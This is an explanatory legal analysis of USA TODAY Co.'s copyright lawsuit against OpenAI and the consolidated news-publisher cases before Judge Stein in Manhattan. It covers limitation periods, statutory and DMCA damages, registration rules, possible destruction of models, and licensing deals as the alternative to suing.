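OpenAI asked in December 2024 for the cases to be brought together in northern California, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Copyright Suit Consolidation Portends Consistency, Risk*. Four of the twelve lawsuits were there and eight were in Manhattan. Nearly all the plaintiffs who responded opposed the plan, partly because newspapers and novelists were making different claims. On April 3, 2025, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation brought the cases together anyway, but in Manhattan. The panel reasoned in its *Transfer Order* (2025) that every plaintiff would need much the same evidence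 about how OpenAI trained its models. Lawyers had told the panel that only four depositions, or sworn interviews of witnesses, had taken place and that the authors' cases alone needed at least forty more. Stein was the natural choice because he already had six of the eight Manhattan cases.

The lawsuits remain separate after the transfer. Each keeps its own plaintiffs, complaint and docket number, and the judge can put newspapers and authors on separate tracks. They mainly share discovery, so OpenAI hands over a document once and a witness need not answer the same questions in twelve cases. In March 2026, for example, magistrate judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give portions of its president's journal to both newspapers and authors, Bloomberg Law reported. Stein also appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, including Steven Lieberman and Jennifer Maisel of Rothwell Figg, according to Bloomberg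 Law's *Judge Picks Firms Arguing Against OpenAI in Consolidated Suit* (2025). Rothwell Figg, which also represents USA TODAY Co., has therefore helped run the older cases since May 2025.

If a publisher later sues elsewhere, the panel can add the case by issuing a conditional transfer order, which takes effect unless someone objects within seven days. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases, the panel issued such an order in autumn 2026 for a suit by Emmerich Newspapers in Mississippi, but a second Mississippi suit, by Boone Newsmedia, had not been transferred as of late November. The court can assign a lawsuit filed in Manhattan directly to Stein, without an order from the panel.

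Stein's authority over a transferred case ends before trial. The panel must then send the case back to the court it came from, unless the parties agree to keep it in Manhattan. Ziff Davis sued in Delaware, so a jury there would ordinarily hear its case. The Times and USA TODAY Co. both filed in Manhattan and would have their trials there. Few transferred cases are sent back, because most settle or end in a ruling first.

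Putting the cases before one judge can delay plaintiffs. When Judge Rakoff still had The Intercept's case, he ordered discovery to finish by August 18, 2025 and scheduled oral argument for October 8, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Rakoff sets schedule for The Intercept v. OpenAI* (2025). Under Stein, the parties filed their summary judgment motions eleven months after that October date. But publishers in the same court no longer get opposite rulings on the same question, as The Intercept and Raw Story did from Rakoff and McMahon.

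### The case from April 2025 to December 2026

Stein issued his first major ruling on April 4, 2025, the day after the transfer. OpenAI and Microsoft had asked him to dismiss parts of the cases brought by the Times, the Daily News group and the Center for Investigative Reporting. He kept the older infringement claims, the contributory infringement claims, some of the DMCA claims and the Daily News group's claim of trademark dilution (the weakening of a famous name through someone else's use of it). He dismissed the unfair competition claims, and IPWatchdog notes that the publishers cannot bring them again.

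In December 2025 Stein also dismissed Ziff Davis's claim of unjust enrichment, a state-law claim that OpenAI had profited unfairly from its articles. He reasoned that federal copyright law displaces the claim because it was in substance a copyright claim. Publishers who sued later therefore knew which theories he would accept. USA TODAY Co. makes three claims, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World notes that the same three remain in the Times's case against OpenAI. The Times's contributory claim against OpenAI was no longer in the case by October 2026, probably because of the Supreme Court's *Cox* decision in March.

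OpenAI's page on the Times case lists two orders from 2026 that narrowed the claims, Rijo reports. One is probably the ruling that Whitford described on August 6 in *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers* (2026). The Times and a group of regional newspapers wanted to allege that Microsoft was more deeply involved in training OpenAI's models. Stein refused because they had not justified changing their theory so late. MLex's *Newspapers file amended US copyright claims against OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026) reports that the eight Daily News papers, which belong to the investment firm Alden Global Capital, filed an amended complaint about two weeks later.

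The timetable slipped several times. In March 2026, Stein let the parties move their final summary judgment briefs from October 16 to November 6. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026) concluded that it was no longer reasonable to expect a ruling in 2026. PPC Land reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and the five news plaintiffs filed motions on September 4. The Authors Guild and its fellow plaintiffs filed theirs the same day. Stein later allowed two more weeks for the briefs.

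The two sides filed their oppositions on October 23. The news plaintiffs answered OpenAI and Microsoft in one 76-page brief, and OpenAI answered the news plaintiffs in 37 pages. Stein accepted the 56 amicus briefs on November 6. If his two-week extension also covered the final replies, they were due around November 20.

The news plaintiffs had still not filed their motion over ChatGPT's answers, which they had postponed because of the sanctions dispute. In November, Stein gave them until November 25 to seek summary judgment on what he called their "grounding and output" claims against OpenAI ("grounding" is another word for retrieval). If they filed, OpenAI's opposition is due on December 11 and their reply on December 18, so Stein will not have all the arguments about retrieval until then. If they did not file, those claims will probably have to wait for a trial.

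OpenAI has asked for oral argument, but no hearing date was public by early December. Stein can rule on the written briefs without a hearing.

### The news suits against OpenAI

The table lists the main lawsuits by American news publishers. The nine regional newspapers that sued in November 2025 include the Boston Herald and the Hartford Courant, according to Infrastructure Brief's *Nine U.S. papers sue OpenAI, Microsoft*. Rothwell Figg represents the nine in the $10 billion suit.

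| Filed | Plaintiffs | Defendants | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 27, 2023 | The New York Times | OpenAI, Microsoft | Summary judgment |
| February 28, 2024 | Raw Story and AlterNet | OpenAI | Revived on appeal, December 4, 2026 |
| February 28, 2024 | The Intercept | OpenAI; judge dismissed Microsoft | Summary judgment |
| April 2024 | Daily News and seven sister papers | OpenAI, Microsoft | Summary judgment |
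| June 2024 | Center for Investigative Reporting | OpenAI, Microsoft | Summary judgment |
| April 2025 | Ziff Davis | OpenAI | Summary judgment; newer models on hold |
| November 26, 2025 | Nine regional newspapers | OpenAI, Microsoft | On hold since December 2025 |
| Late 2025 | U.S. News & World Report | OpenAI | On hold since December 2025 |
| June 24, 2026 | Richner Communications and others, nearly 400 papers | OpenAI, Microsoft | No ruling reported |
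| September 4, 2026 | The Seattle Times and Newsday | OpenAI, Microsoft | No ruling reported |
| October 8, 2026 | USA TODAY Co. and 13 affiliates | OpenAI | No ruling reported |

Encyclopaedia Britannica also sued early in 2026 (Courthouse News, *Newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for mass copyright infringement*, 2026). WikiHow and the Argentine news publisher Editorial Perfil followed in August (Abu-Fadel, *Seattle Times and Newsday join publisher AI lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft*, 2026).

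USA TODAY Co.'s case covers 19 newspapers, more than twice the Daily News group's eight. Richner's group has about twenty times as many as USA TODAY Co., and Constantin (2026), in *400 newspapers sue OpenAI and Microsoft over AI*, called that group's suit the largest the local press had brought. But the number of newspapers is a poor measure of a claim's size. USA TODAY Co. and Richner's group both say that OpenAI copied "hundreds of thousands" of articles, so if their totals are similar, USA TODAY Co. is claiming about twenty times as many per newspaper.

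Unusually for a newspaper publisher, USA TODAY Co. did not sue Microsoft alongside OpenAI. This is probably because it signed an AI licensing deal with Microsoft in 2025 and did not want to sue a paying customer. Stein's August ruling had also made Microsoft a less attractive target. Without Microsoft in the case, the publishers lose a second wealthy defendant but don't have to prove what it contributed to OpenAI's training.

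The suit also came very late in the older cases. The news plaintiffs had finished gathering evidence months earlier, and both sides had already filed briefs telling Stein what they thought it proved. USA TODAY Co. could read the public versions before it filed, but it could no longer add evidence about local newspapers to the record Stein will use for his first decision on fair use.

### The three-year limit

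A copyright owner has to sue within three years after the claim "accrued". Some judges count from the day of the copying, which is called the injury rule. Others use the discovery rule and count from the day the owner discovered the copying or, with reasonable care, should have discovered it.

If OpenAI copied the Free Press's 2017 water main article for WebText in early 2018, the injury rule would have given the newspaper until early 2021 to sue, nearly two years before ChatGPT existed. Under the discovery rule, the Free Press might still have time, depending on when it should have realised what OpenAI had done. The Second Circuit has used the discovery rule in copyright cases since 2014, so Stein must too. Each new infringement also has its own three-year limit. If OpenAI copied the article again in 2025 for a newer model, the newspaper could sue over that copy until 2028 under either rule.

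OpenAI argued that the first three news plaintiffs had sued too late because it had trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 more than three years earlier. Stein rejected the argument in April 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025) explains that the complaints did not show that the publishers knew, or should have known, about the training in 2019 and 2020. Few articles about OpenAI's products existed then, and OpenAI could not identify anything that should have led publishers to look for them.

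One of those few articles was in the Times itself, whose reporter Cade Metz wrote about OpenAI's work more than three years before the newspaper sued, as Eric Goldman's blog notes. Stein was not persuaded that this started the limitations period, since a newspaper can report on a technology without realising that the developer copied its archive. He also rejected the argument that a "sophisticated publisher" like the Times had a special duty to act promptly. He wrote that copyright owners have no "general duty to police" the world for infringement, according to The Fashion Law's *New York Times Clears First Legal Hurdle in Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

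The ruling helps USA TODAY Co. less than it helped the Times because the relevant date is later. The court considered what the Times should have known by December 27, 2020, but for USA TODAY Co. the question is what the publishers should have known by October 8, 2023. By then ChatGPT had been public for ten months, several groups of authors had sued OpenAI over training, and OpenAI had announced a way for websites to block its training crawler. According to The Fashion Law, Stein found that the first plaintiffs had no reason to investigate until well after OpenAI's products gained widespread attention. OpenAI can argue that the publishers did have reason to investigate during the first nine months of 2023.

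The publishers can answer that knowing a company trains on web pages is different from knowing it copied particular articles, and that OpenAI had stopped publishing details of its training data by then. But the WebText domain list had been public since 2019, and a suspicious newspaper could have checked it. OpenAI will want to know what USA TODAY Co.'s executives and lawyers wrote to each other about ChatGPT in 2023, including when the company first considered blocking the crawler. Because this is a question of fact, Stein would probably not settle it on a motion to dismiss.

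A more distant risk is that the Supreme Court could narrow the discovery rule. In a 2024 music copyright case, *Warner Chappell v. Nealy*, the Court assumed that the rule applied without deciding whether it should. Weil's *Litigation Trends 2025* (2025) describes Justice Gorsuch's dissent, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, which would limit the rule to cases of fraud or concealment. If a majority agreed, the publishers would probably lose their claims over WebText and GPT-3. Claims over recent models and over ChatGPT's answers in 2026 would survive, because that copying is less than three years old.

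### Whether the limit explains the suits of 2026

No event certainly started the clock for every publisher, but a cautious lawyer would have had several dates in mind.

| What might have alerted a publisher | Date | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 30, 2022 | November 30, 2025 |
| First authors sue OpenAI over training | June 28, 2023 | June 28, 2026 |
| OpenAI lets websites block its training crawler | August 7, 2023 | August 7, 2026 |
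| The New York Times sues | December 27, 2023 | December 27, 2026 |

The nine regional newspapers sued four days before the first of these anniversaries, and Richner's group sued four days before the second. USA TODAY Co. missed the first three but filed 80 days before the last. The Times's complaint included a count of its entries in WebText, so a large newspaper company would struggle to argue after that that it had no reason to look for its own entries.

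It seems reasonable to infer that the limit drove at least some of these suits, though matches like these are easy to find when looking for anniversaries. A better reason to believe it is that publishers otherwise had little to gain by suing when they did. They could have waited for Stein's fair use ruling without losing anything, then sued with a much better idea of their chances. The older newspaper suits were not class actions, so they did not pause the time limit for other publishers. A publisher that files a complaint preserves its claims, even if the judge then puts the case on hold for a year.

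Other motives probably mattered too. *Newsday sues OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright infringement* (D'Auria, 2026) quotes a Newsday spokesperson on protecting the newspaper's "significant investments" in its content. A lawsuit can also pressure OpenAI to negotiate, and by mid-2026 the older cases had produced evidence that a new plaintiff could use. USA TODAY Co. may also have had a private agreement with OpenAI to pause the deadline for suing while they talked, as companies often do. In that case the dates would mean much less.

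### Whether USA TODAY Co.'s case has joined the group

As of early December 2026, there was no public report that the court had added USA TODAY Co.'s case to the multidistrict litigation or paused it. PayAuthors noted only that the publishers had filed in the district where that litigation is being heard.

Both steps are likely. On December 12, 2025, Stein ordered the nine regional newspapers and U.S. News & World Report to explain why he should not pause their new cases until he had ruled on summary judgment. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *U.S. News & World Report, California Newspapers agree to stay lawsuits* (2025) reported a week later that they had agreed to the pause. Rothwell Figg represented the regional newspapers, so the same lawyers have already accepted a pause in a very similar case. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Following a joint stipulation, Judge Thompson severs Carreyrou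 v. OpenAI* (2026) also predicted a pause when a California judge split off the book author John Carreyrou's claims against OpenAI and sent them to Stein.

Ziff Davis, by contrast, sued in April 2025, early enough to take part in discovery, and its case stayed in the main group even though OpenAI tried to have it paused for falling behind. But Ziff Davis's claims about GPT-5 and other recent models are on hold. If Stein treats GPT-5.6 the same way, USA TODAY Co.'s newest evidence will have to wait even if the rest of its case proceeds.

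A pause would normally also suspend OpenAI's deadline to answer the complaint, so the publishers could spend most of 2027 not knowing which allegations OpenAI admits. Losing evidence is a smaller worry, because OpenAI must preserve anything relevant to the case even during a pause.

### What a ruling would mean for a publisher outside the motions

A trial judge's decision is not binding precedent, even for the same judge in another case, so Stein's ruling in the Times case would not bind him in USA TODAY Co.'s. But he would be unlikely to read the same statute differently a few months later. He might ask the publishers to explain why their case should have a different outcome.

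If OpenAI wins on pretraining, the publishers can still argue the point, because a court generally cannot bind someone who had no chance to take part in the case. They would need facts that the news plaintiffs lacked, such as evidence of dilution in local news. Their claims over GPT-5.6's retrieval would also remain, because the pending motions do not cover that model.

If OpenAI loses an earlier publisher's case, USA TODAY Co. might be able to use issue preclusion as well as cite the ruling as precedent. Issue preclusion can stop a party that has fully argued an issue and lost from arguing it again against a new opponent. The Supreme Court approved this use in 1979, but told trial judges to be wary of plaintiffs who could easily have joined the earlier case and instead waited to see who won. OpenAI would certainly raise that objection, since USA TODAY Co. sued nearly three years after the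 Times. USA TODAY Co. could reply that it filed before anyone knew the result.

USA TODAY Co. would also have to show that the issue was the same in both cases. A finding that OpenAI copied whole articles into WebText would readily apply to its case, but a finding that ChatGPT harmed the market for the Times's archive would be weak evidence of harm to the Indianapolis Star. Preclusion also requires a sufficiently final decision, so if OpenAI lost and then settled with the Times before judgment, USA TODAY Co. might be able to cite the ruling only as persuasive authority. Either way, it would have to prove infringement article by article.

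Stein could also decide that the facts are in dispute and leave fair use to a jury, which would give later publishers the least guidance and the longest wait. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) described the September motions as a step before a possible trial.

An appeal could change the position of everyone on the list, as Raw Story's did on standing. If the Second Circuit decided whether market dilution counts as harm, Stein would have to apply that rule to the Arizona Republic as well as the Times. If the ruling rested on evidence specific to the Times, he would have more freedom to decide the other cases differently.

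The losing side may not be able to appeal immediately, because appeals courts normally wait for a final judgment, and an order sending fair use to a jury is not one. A judge can ask the appeals court to take an important legal question early, as the trial judge did in *ROSS*, or enter judgment on some claims while others continue. The Third Circuit decided *ROSS* about 19 months after the trial judge's February 2025 ruling. At that pace, if Stein ruled early in 2027 and allowed an immediate appeal, the Second Circuit would decide in the second half of 2028. In the meantime, USA TODAY Co. could file an amicus brief and ask Stein to restart its own case, but he would have good reason to keep the case on hold until he knew which rule to apply.

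## The damages and court orders sought

The publishers are seeking more than $250 million in damages, a jury trial, and the destruction of every GPT model that OpenAI built with their articles, Editor & Publisher reported. Copyright plaintiffs normally also ask for an injunction, which here would bar OpenAI from further infringement.

No public account explains how the publishers arrived at $250 million. Editor & Publisher gives no basis for the figure, and PayAuthors' summary of the complaint doesn't mention a sum. The figure has little legal force, because a federal court awards a winning plaintiff what the law and the evidence support, even if the complaint asked for less. The nine regional newspapers that sued in November 2025, with the same lawyers, asked for "in excess of $10 billion", Maio reported in the Orange County Register. That sum is 40 times as large, although fewer than half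 as many papers were suing.

### Losses, profits or a fixed sum

A copyright owner who wins can recover either its actual losses plus the infringer's profits from the infringement, or statutory damages, a sum for each infringed work that requires no proof of loss. The owner can choose between them at any time before final judgment.

The publishers would struggle to prove large losses because the evidence that ChatGPT took their readers is weak. They would probably have to claim the licence fees OpenAI should have paid. Recent deals range from perhaps $3 million a year for an Indian newspaper group to as much as $50 million a year for News Corp, according to Tobitt.

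Under the U.S. Code, a copyright owner seeking the infringer's profits has to prove only the infringer's gross revenue. The infringer then has to prove its expenses and how much of the profit came from other sources. But in 2001 the Second Circuit, ruling on an eyewear designer's claim against the Gap, limited "gross revenue" to revenue reasonably related to the infringement. USA TODAY's articles were such a small part of GPT-3's training data that OpenAI could argue they earned it almost nothing.

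Statutory damages avoid these problems. The U.S. Code (2024) sets them at $750 to $30,000 per work, "as the court considers just", and allows up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. According to the notes to the statute published by GovInfo, the range applies "no matter how many acts of infringement are involved". If OpenAI trained five models on the same article, the publisher would still get one award for it, though a jury could increase it.

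Either side can insist that a jury set the amount of damages. The Supreme Court established this in 1998 in the case of C. Elvin Feltner, whose television stations had shown 440 episodes without a valid licence. The judge had set damages at $20,000 an episode, or $8.8 million. After the ruling, the jury at a new trial awarded $31.68 million.

### Why registration dates matter

A publisher has to register a US work with the Copyright Office before suing over it. To collect statutory damages or legal fees from OpenAI, it must have registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of first publishing it. A publisher that registered later can still sue, but it can recover only its losses and OpenAI's profits.

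Suppose OpenAI copied the Free Press's March 2017 water main article into WebText early in 2018. The newspaper can claim at least $750 if it registered that day's issue in May 2017. If it registered the issue only in September 2026, to prepare for the lawsuit, it has to prove what a licence for the article would have cost, which might be a few dollars.

Newer copying may not entitle the publishers to the larger award of statutory damages. The Second Circuit has refused statutory damages for infringement that began before the work was registered, and courts often treat repeated copying of a work by the same defendant as one continuing infringement. The publishers could reply that fetching an article for a ChatGPT user in 2026 is a different act from training on it in 2018.

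The Copyright Office lets a newspaper register a calendar month of issues with one application and one fee. The registration also covers the articles in them if the newspaper owns those articles outright, which excludes agency stories and some freelance work.

Registration is more of a problem for stories that appeared only online. Fortune (2024) reported that print publications could register in bulk but digital ones could not, which helps explain why The Intercept, Raw Story and AlterNet sued under the DMCA. The Copyright Office opened monthly group registration to news websites in July 2024. The publishers may have no timely registration for online-only articles published before then, unless they registered them another way.

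OpenAI has already challenged the news plaintiffs on these grounds. It disputes the ownership and registration of millions of their articles, according to PayAuthors. It also says the plaintiffs' own experts found that only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million articles in the case were used in training, PPC Land reported. The Times and the Daily News have asked for summary judgment only on close matches, where at least 80 percent of an article's three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two share a run of 16 words. They would leave weaker matches to a jury. USA TODAY Co. will need similar evidence for each article, along with a registration certificate with the right date.

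### Whether the "work" is an article or an issue

Under the statute, "all the parts of a compilation or derivative work constitute one work" when a court calculates statutory damages. An issue of a newspaper is a compilation. If the rule applies, OpenAI would owe one award for each issue of the Arizona Republic it copied from, regardless of how many articles it copied.

The news plaintiffs have asked Judge Stein to rule that damages are counted per article. OpenAI opposes this, and he has not decided. The Times, for example, is suing over 6,030,928 articles published from 1928 to 2024. At $750 each, they would bring about $4.5 billion, consistent with the "billions of dollars in statutory and actual damages" in its *Redlined Third Amended Complaint*. If damages were counted per issue instead, one issue a day over those years would come to about 35,400 issues, or about $27 million at the same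 rate.

The table shows how many works would be needed to reach $250 million for USA TODAY Co. The last column is only an illustration. It counts each issue as one work and assumes that all 19 newspapers publish every day, for a total of 6,935 issues a year.

| Award per work | Works needed for $250 million | Time needed to publish that many issues |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | 333,333 | 48 years |
| $30,000 | 8,333 | 14 months |
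| $150,000 | 1,667 | 88 days |

On those assumptions, damages for one year's issues would total $5.2 million at the minimum and $208 million at $30,000 per issue. The true figures would be lower, because USA TODAY prints only on weekdays and the publishers may be unable to prove that OpenAI copied anything from some issues.

If each article counts as a separate work, the publishers could reach $250 million without proving wilfulness or asking for more than the minimum statutory damages. They would need 333,333 articles, which is consistent with their allegation that OpenAI copied "hundreds of thousands". They may have chosen the $250 million figure this way, but that is a guess.

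Most federal appeals courts would ask whether each article has independent economic value, meaning value apart from the compilation (Soocher, 2024, *Fifth Circuit Rejects Majority 'Independent Economic Value' Test for Infringement Damages*). In *VHT, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2023), the Ninth Circuit applied this test to a photography company whose pictures appeared on the property website Zillow. The company had registered 2,700 photographs as part of a database, but it had also registered the individual images and licensed them one at a time or by property, so the court allowed a separate award for each photograph.

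Stein has to follow the Second Circuit, which rejected that test in 2010. In that case, the court gave two musicians one award per album because they had chosen to issue their songs as albums, even though listeners could also buy the songs individually. In 2016 the same court allowed separate awards for songs that record companies had themselves sold as singles.

The publishers can argue that articles on a newspaper website are like the record companies' singles. The Free Press gave its water main article its own headline and web address, readers could open it without seeing the rest of the day's news, and OpenAI copied the web page, not the printed issue. OpenAI can answer that the newspaper registered an issue and should not get sixty awards from one registration.

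A Texas case over a professor's email newsletter supports OpenAI. In *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. v. Thomas Britton Harris*, in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal and Barron's accused Harris of sending 6,186 of its articles to at least 822 people over about ten years. It dropped its infringement claims for 690 articles because it had no registrations for them. Dow Jones argued that each article should count as a work because it sold licences for individual articles. Harris complained that counting articles would at least quadruple the number of awards. A magistrate judge recommended one award per issue of a publication, because Dow Jones had registered issues.

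The magistrate judge recommended stricter limits for websites. Dow Jones had registered some online articles as updates to a database, and the judge would have allowed only one award per registration, including for a registration that covered three months of changes to the Barron's site. A Texas magistrate judge's view does not bind Stein, but few other cases have such similar facts, and the recommendation suggests that how a newspaper registered its articles years ago could change the damages many times over.

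The Times's chief executive has said the paper spends close to $2 billion a year producing about half a million works, according to PPC Land. That is about $4,000 each, so $750 for an original investigation seems low. But OpenAI points to works such as a 1976 television schedule for the Winter Olympics and a list of Colorado snow totals, for which $750 seems far too high.

### Where in the range an award might fall

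Judges and juries usually award statutory damages near the bottom of the statutory range. Sprigman (2024) examined 277 such awards made between January 2009 and May 2020. The most common was $750 per work, and more than half were below $6,000. At $6,000 per work, the publishers would need about 41,700 works to reach $250 million.

To recover more than $30,000 per work, the plaintiffs have to prove that OpenAI infringed wilfully, meaning it knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. Rothwell Figg makes this argument for the Daily News group in the *Redlined Third Amended Complaint*, which says OpenAI "knew or should have known" that training involved unauthorised copying on a massive scale. It also mentions a reported clash in late 2023 between Altman and a member of OpenAI's board.

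"Should have known" describes carelessness, which may fall short of recklessness. OpenAI can also argue that it honestly believed its copying was fair use and had good reason to after the Google Books decision. Two California judges and the Justice Department have since supported at least part of its position. The publishers' case is stronger for copying after 2023, when OpenAI knew that newspapers objected, and would be stronger still if OpenAI obtained their pages despite the blocks that USA TODAY Co. introduced in 2025.

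A jury that finds wilful infringement can award the maximum statutory damages. In 2013 a Manhattan jury found that the news agency Agence France-Presse and Getty Images had wilfully infringed Daniel Morel's copyright in his photographs of the Haiti earthquake. It awarded $1.2 million for eight pictures, or $150,000 each, plus $20,000 under the DMCA.

Nobody has tested such rates on hundreds of thousands of works. At $150,000 each, even 200,000 articles would come to $30 billion. The Supreme Court said in 1919 that a penalty set by statute is unconstitutional if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense", and OpenAI would certainly cite that ruling. A judge can also reduce the total by choosing an amount per work near the minimum.

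### What the DMCA claim could add

Sterne Kessler's *Newsrooms vs. Neural Nets* (2025) explains that a publisher can choose either actual damages plus the violator's profits or statutory damages for the removal of bylines and copyright notices. Statutory damages range from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. They would total $250 million for 100,000 violations at the minimum or 10,000 at the maximum.

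The Section 1202 claim could therefore be worth more than the infringement claim. Its minimum award is more than three times as high, its damages provision doesn't contain the compilation rule, and late registration generally doesn't matter. If each of the 83,266 usatoday.com entries in WebText counted as a violation, the minimum would be about $208 million, not including the other 18 newspapers' claims.

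The statute does not define a violation. OpenAI could argue that it committed one violation when it ran an extractor over a whole dataset, while the publishers would count every article that lost its byline. In 2007 a Pennsylvania judge counted the defendant's acts, treating the Associated Press's distribution of a photograph to its many subscribers as a single violation. Under that reasoning, a publisher cannot count every recipient, but the ruling does not settle how to count one program that processes thousands of different articles.

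### The Anthropic settlement

The obvious comparison is Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A judge gave the agreement final approval in July 2026. Cleary Gottlieb's *The open questions in US generative AI copyright litigation* puts the payment at about $3,000 per book, which implies roughly 500,000 books.

Many of the seven million copies Anthropic downloaded were duplicates, and the class included only books that met certain conditions, such as being registered before the download or within three months of publication. The newspapers' totals could shrink in the same way.

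At $3,000 per work, USA TODAY Co. would need about 83,000 eligible articles to reach $250 million. If each newspaper issue counts as one work instead, a full year of issues from all 19 newspapers would come to only $21 million.

The settlement price reflects facts that are absent from the newspapers' case. Judge Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on training, so its remaining risk came from the pirated library. It faced a trial over about 500,000 works, with a possible award of $150,000 for each, or $75 billion in all, and it could not easily dispute that each book was a separate work. Settling for 2 percent of that total was reasonable even for a company with good arguments. OpenAI allegedly took the newspapers' articles from open websites and an archive of those sites, and it can still argue that this copying was fair use.

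The publishers can use the settlement figure of $3,000 per book in negotiations, because it shows what an AI company will pay when it faces a jury trial over many registered works. But the settlement sets no precedent, and each book may have taken years to write.

### When a court would grant an injunction

Winning on infringement does not automatically entitle a publisher to an injunction. Under the test that the Supreme Court set out in a 2006 patent case against eBay, which the Second Circuit also applies to copyright, a plaintiff has to show that:

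- it has suffered an injury that cannot be repaired;
- money would not be adequate compensation;
- the balance of hardship between the two sides favours an order;
- an order would not harm the public interest.

The second requirement is awkward for USA TODAY Co. because it already sells AI companies access to its journalism. OpenAI can argue that money would therefore be enough to compensate the publishers. The publishers can answer that it is hard to put a value on losing readers and their habit of visiting a newspaper, and that publishers should be able to choose their customers.

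In March 2025 a California judge refused to stop Anthropic from training on music publishers' song lyrics while their lawsuit continued. The judge found that the publishers had not shown irreparable harm and that the order they wanted was too vague, partly because it covered a large and growing number of songs. A plaintiff can get such an order more easily after winning the case than before trial, but the order would still have to specify which articles OpenAI must avoid, and the 19 newspapers publish more every hour.

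Retrieval is the easiest activity to restrain. Stein could order OpenAI not to fetch pages from a list of domains, or to keep long copied passages out of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI already has systems for both. He could also require it to leave those domains out of future training data, although copies of their articles on other websites might still be included.

### Whether a court could order the models destroyed

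Under Section 503 of the Copyright Act, a court may, in its final judgment, order the destruction or "other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of plates, moulds, tapes and other articles that can be used to reproduce them. Congress wrote the provision with objects such as bootleg records and printing plates in mind.

An order to delete infringing copies fits training datasets fairly well. If OpenAI still has WebText on its servers and a court finds that making it was infringement, the court can order the company to delete the publishers' articles. Deleting them would not change any model that had already finished training.

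To get a court order covering the models, the publishers would have to show either that the parameters are infringing copies or that a model is an article used to make such copies. The first argument depends on whether the models memorised the publishers' work. The second does not depend on what the parameters contain, but a GPT model differs from a printing plate, which reproduces the same page every time, because most of its output is other material, such as recipes and computer code, and it very rarely reproduces a newspaper passage.

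The Times asked for the same remedy in 2023, and so did the nine regional newspapers, according to The Decoder. The Federal Trade Commission obtained a similar remedy in a 2021 settlement, in which the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete face recognition models it had developed with customers' pictures. Those models had a narrow purpose, and the case was about deceiving customers. Anthropic's settlement required it to destroy the pirated book files but let it keep its models.

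A judge would find it hard to justify destroying a model when hundreds of millions of people use it and only a small fraction of its training text infringed. Nobody can reliably remove one newspaper's contribution from the model's parameters. OpenAI could train a replacement without the articles, at great cost, or suppress them in the existing model. But *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* showed that further training can bring suppressed text back.

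The Supreme Court faced a similar objection in 2001, when freelance writers sued The New York Times and other publishers for putting their articles into electronic databases without permission. The publishers warned that a ruling for the writers would leave gaps in the historical record. The Court ruled for the writers, but said that an injunction did not have to follow and that the parties could agree on payment instead. OpenAI can use that part of the opinion against newspapers. If Stein refused to order destruction, he could limit the publishers to damages for past copying and let the two sides negotiate a price for continued use.

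An order might also be ineffective against GPT-2, the model for which the publishers have the best evidence. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText and released it in full to the public in November 2019. Anyone could download and keep the parameters, so OpenAI cannot destroy every copy. Microsoft, which is not a defendant, has a licence to OpenAI's technology. A federal injunction can bind outsiders who know of it and act together with the defendant, but the publishers would probably have to argue separately that it covered Microsoft's copies of newer models.

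## Licensing deals as the alternative to suing

If Judge Stein found infringement but declined to order the models destroyed, USA TODAY Co. and OpenAI would probably have to agree on a price for the articles. Many publishers agreed on a price without suing. Nearly twenty media groups had signed licensing deals with OpenAI by December 2025, according to CJR's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025). USA TODAY Co. has signed deals with Perplexity, Microsoft and Meta.

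### What a news licence contains

A news licence is a contract that lets an AI company use a publisher's articles in certain ways, usually for a fee. The two sides almost never publish the contract, so outsiders depend on press releases, earnings calls and leaks.

Training rights would let a company put the Free Press's water main article into a dataset and train models on it. Retrieval and display rights would let it fetch the article when someone asks why Maple Street is closed and show them a summary or quotation. Tobitt notes that the deals commonly let tools like ChatGPT draw on a publisher's articles to answer questions. The New York Times's 2025 agreement with Amazon also covers training. It lets Amazon train its models on the newspaper's articles and show summaries and short excerpts in products such as its Alexa voice assistant. The Washington Post described summaries, quotations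 and links in ChatGPT when it announced its deal with OpenAI in April 2025, but did not mention training.

The difference between retrieval and training licences matters most when the contract ends. An AI company can stop fetching articles on the day a retrieval licence expires, but it cannot remove them from a model it has already trained. A training licence therefore needs to say which models it covers and whether the company may keep running them after it expires.

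Digiday's *USA Today Co.’s AI licensing deals drive ‘notable’ revenue in Q1* reports that Mike Reed, USA TODAY Co.'s chief executive, expects live news to become more valuable than the archive, because an AI company can use the archive only once to train a model. "Once" is too strong, since developers do train new models on old data, but a company that already holds a copy of the archive has little reason to pay for it again unless the contract limits how it can use that copy. Reed also said that USA TODAY Co. is digitising more of its old newspapers, which no AI company has been able to train on. Those pages may be worth more than articles that crawlers have been collecting for years.

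Some contracts set a fixed fee and others pay by use. OpenAI's 2024 deal with the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith has a fixed part and a variable part. Perplexity set up a $42.5 million pool for publishers, CJR reports. It divides the money by how often people open a publisher's articles in Perplexity's Comet browser, how often the articles appear in the browser's AI search results, and how often Comet's AI agent uses them to complete a task. A newspaper that accounted for 1 percent of that use would get $425,000. Payment by use shifts the risk that nobody wants the articles from the AI company to the publisher, which also has to trust the AI company's count or bargain for the right to audit it.

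Publishers usually want links and credit as well. These are worth less than they sound, since people seldom click the links in AI answers.

OpenAI would also want a release, in which the publisher gives up its claims over past copying. Part of the fee would then be a settlement of those claims, making the fee a poor guide to the price of future use alone. The publisher can license only what it owns, so a news agency's story in the Free Press would normally fall outside the deal.

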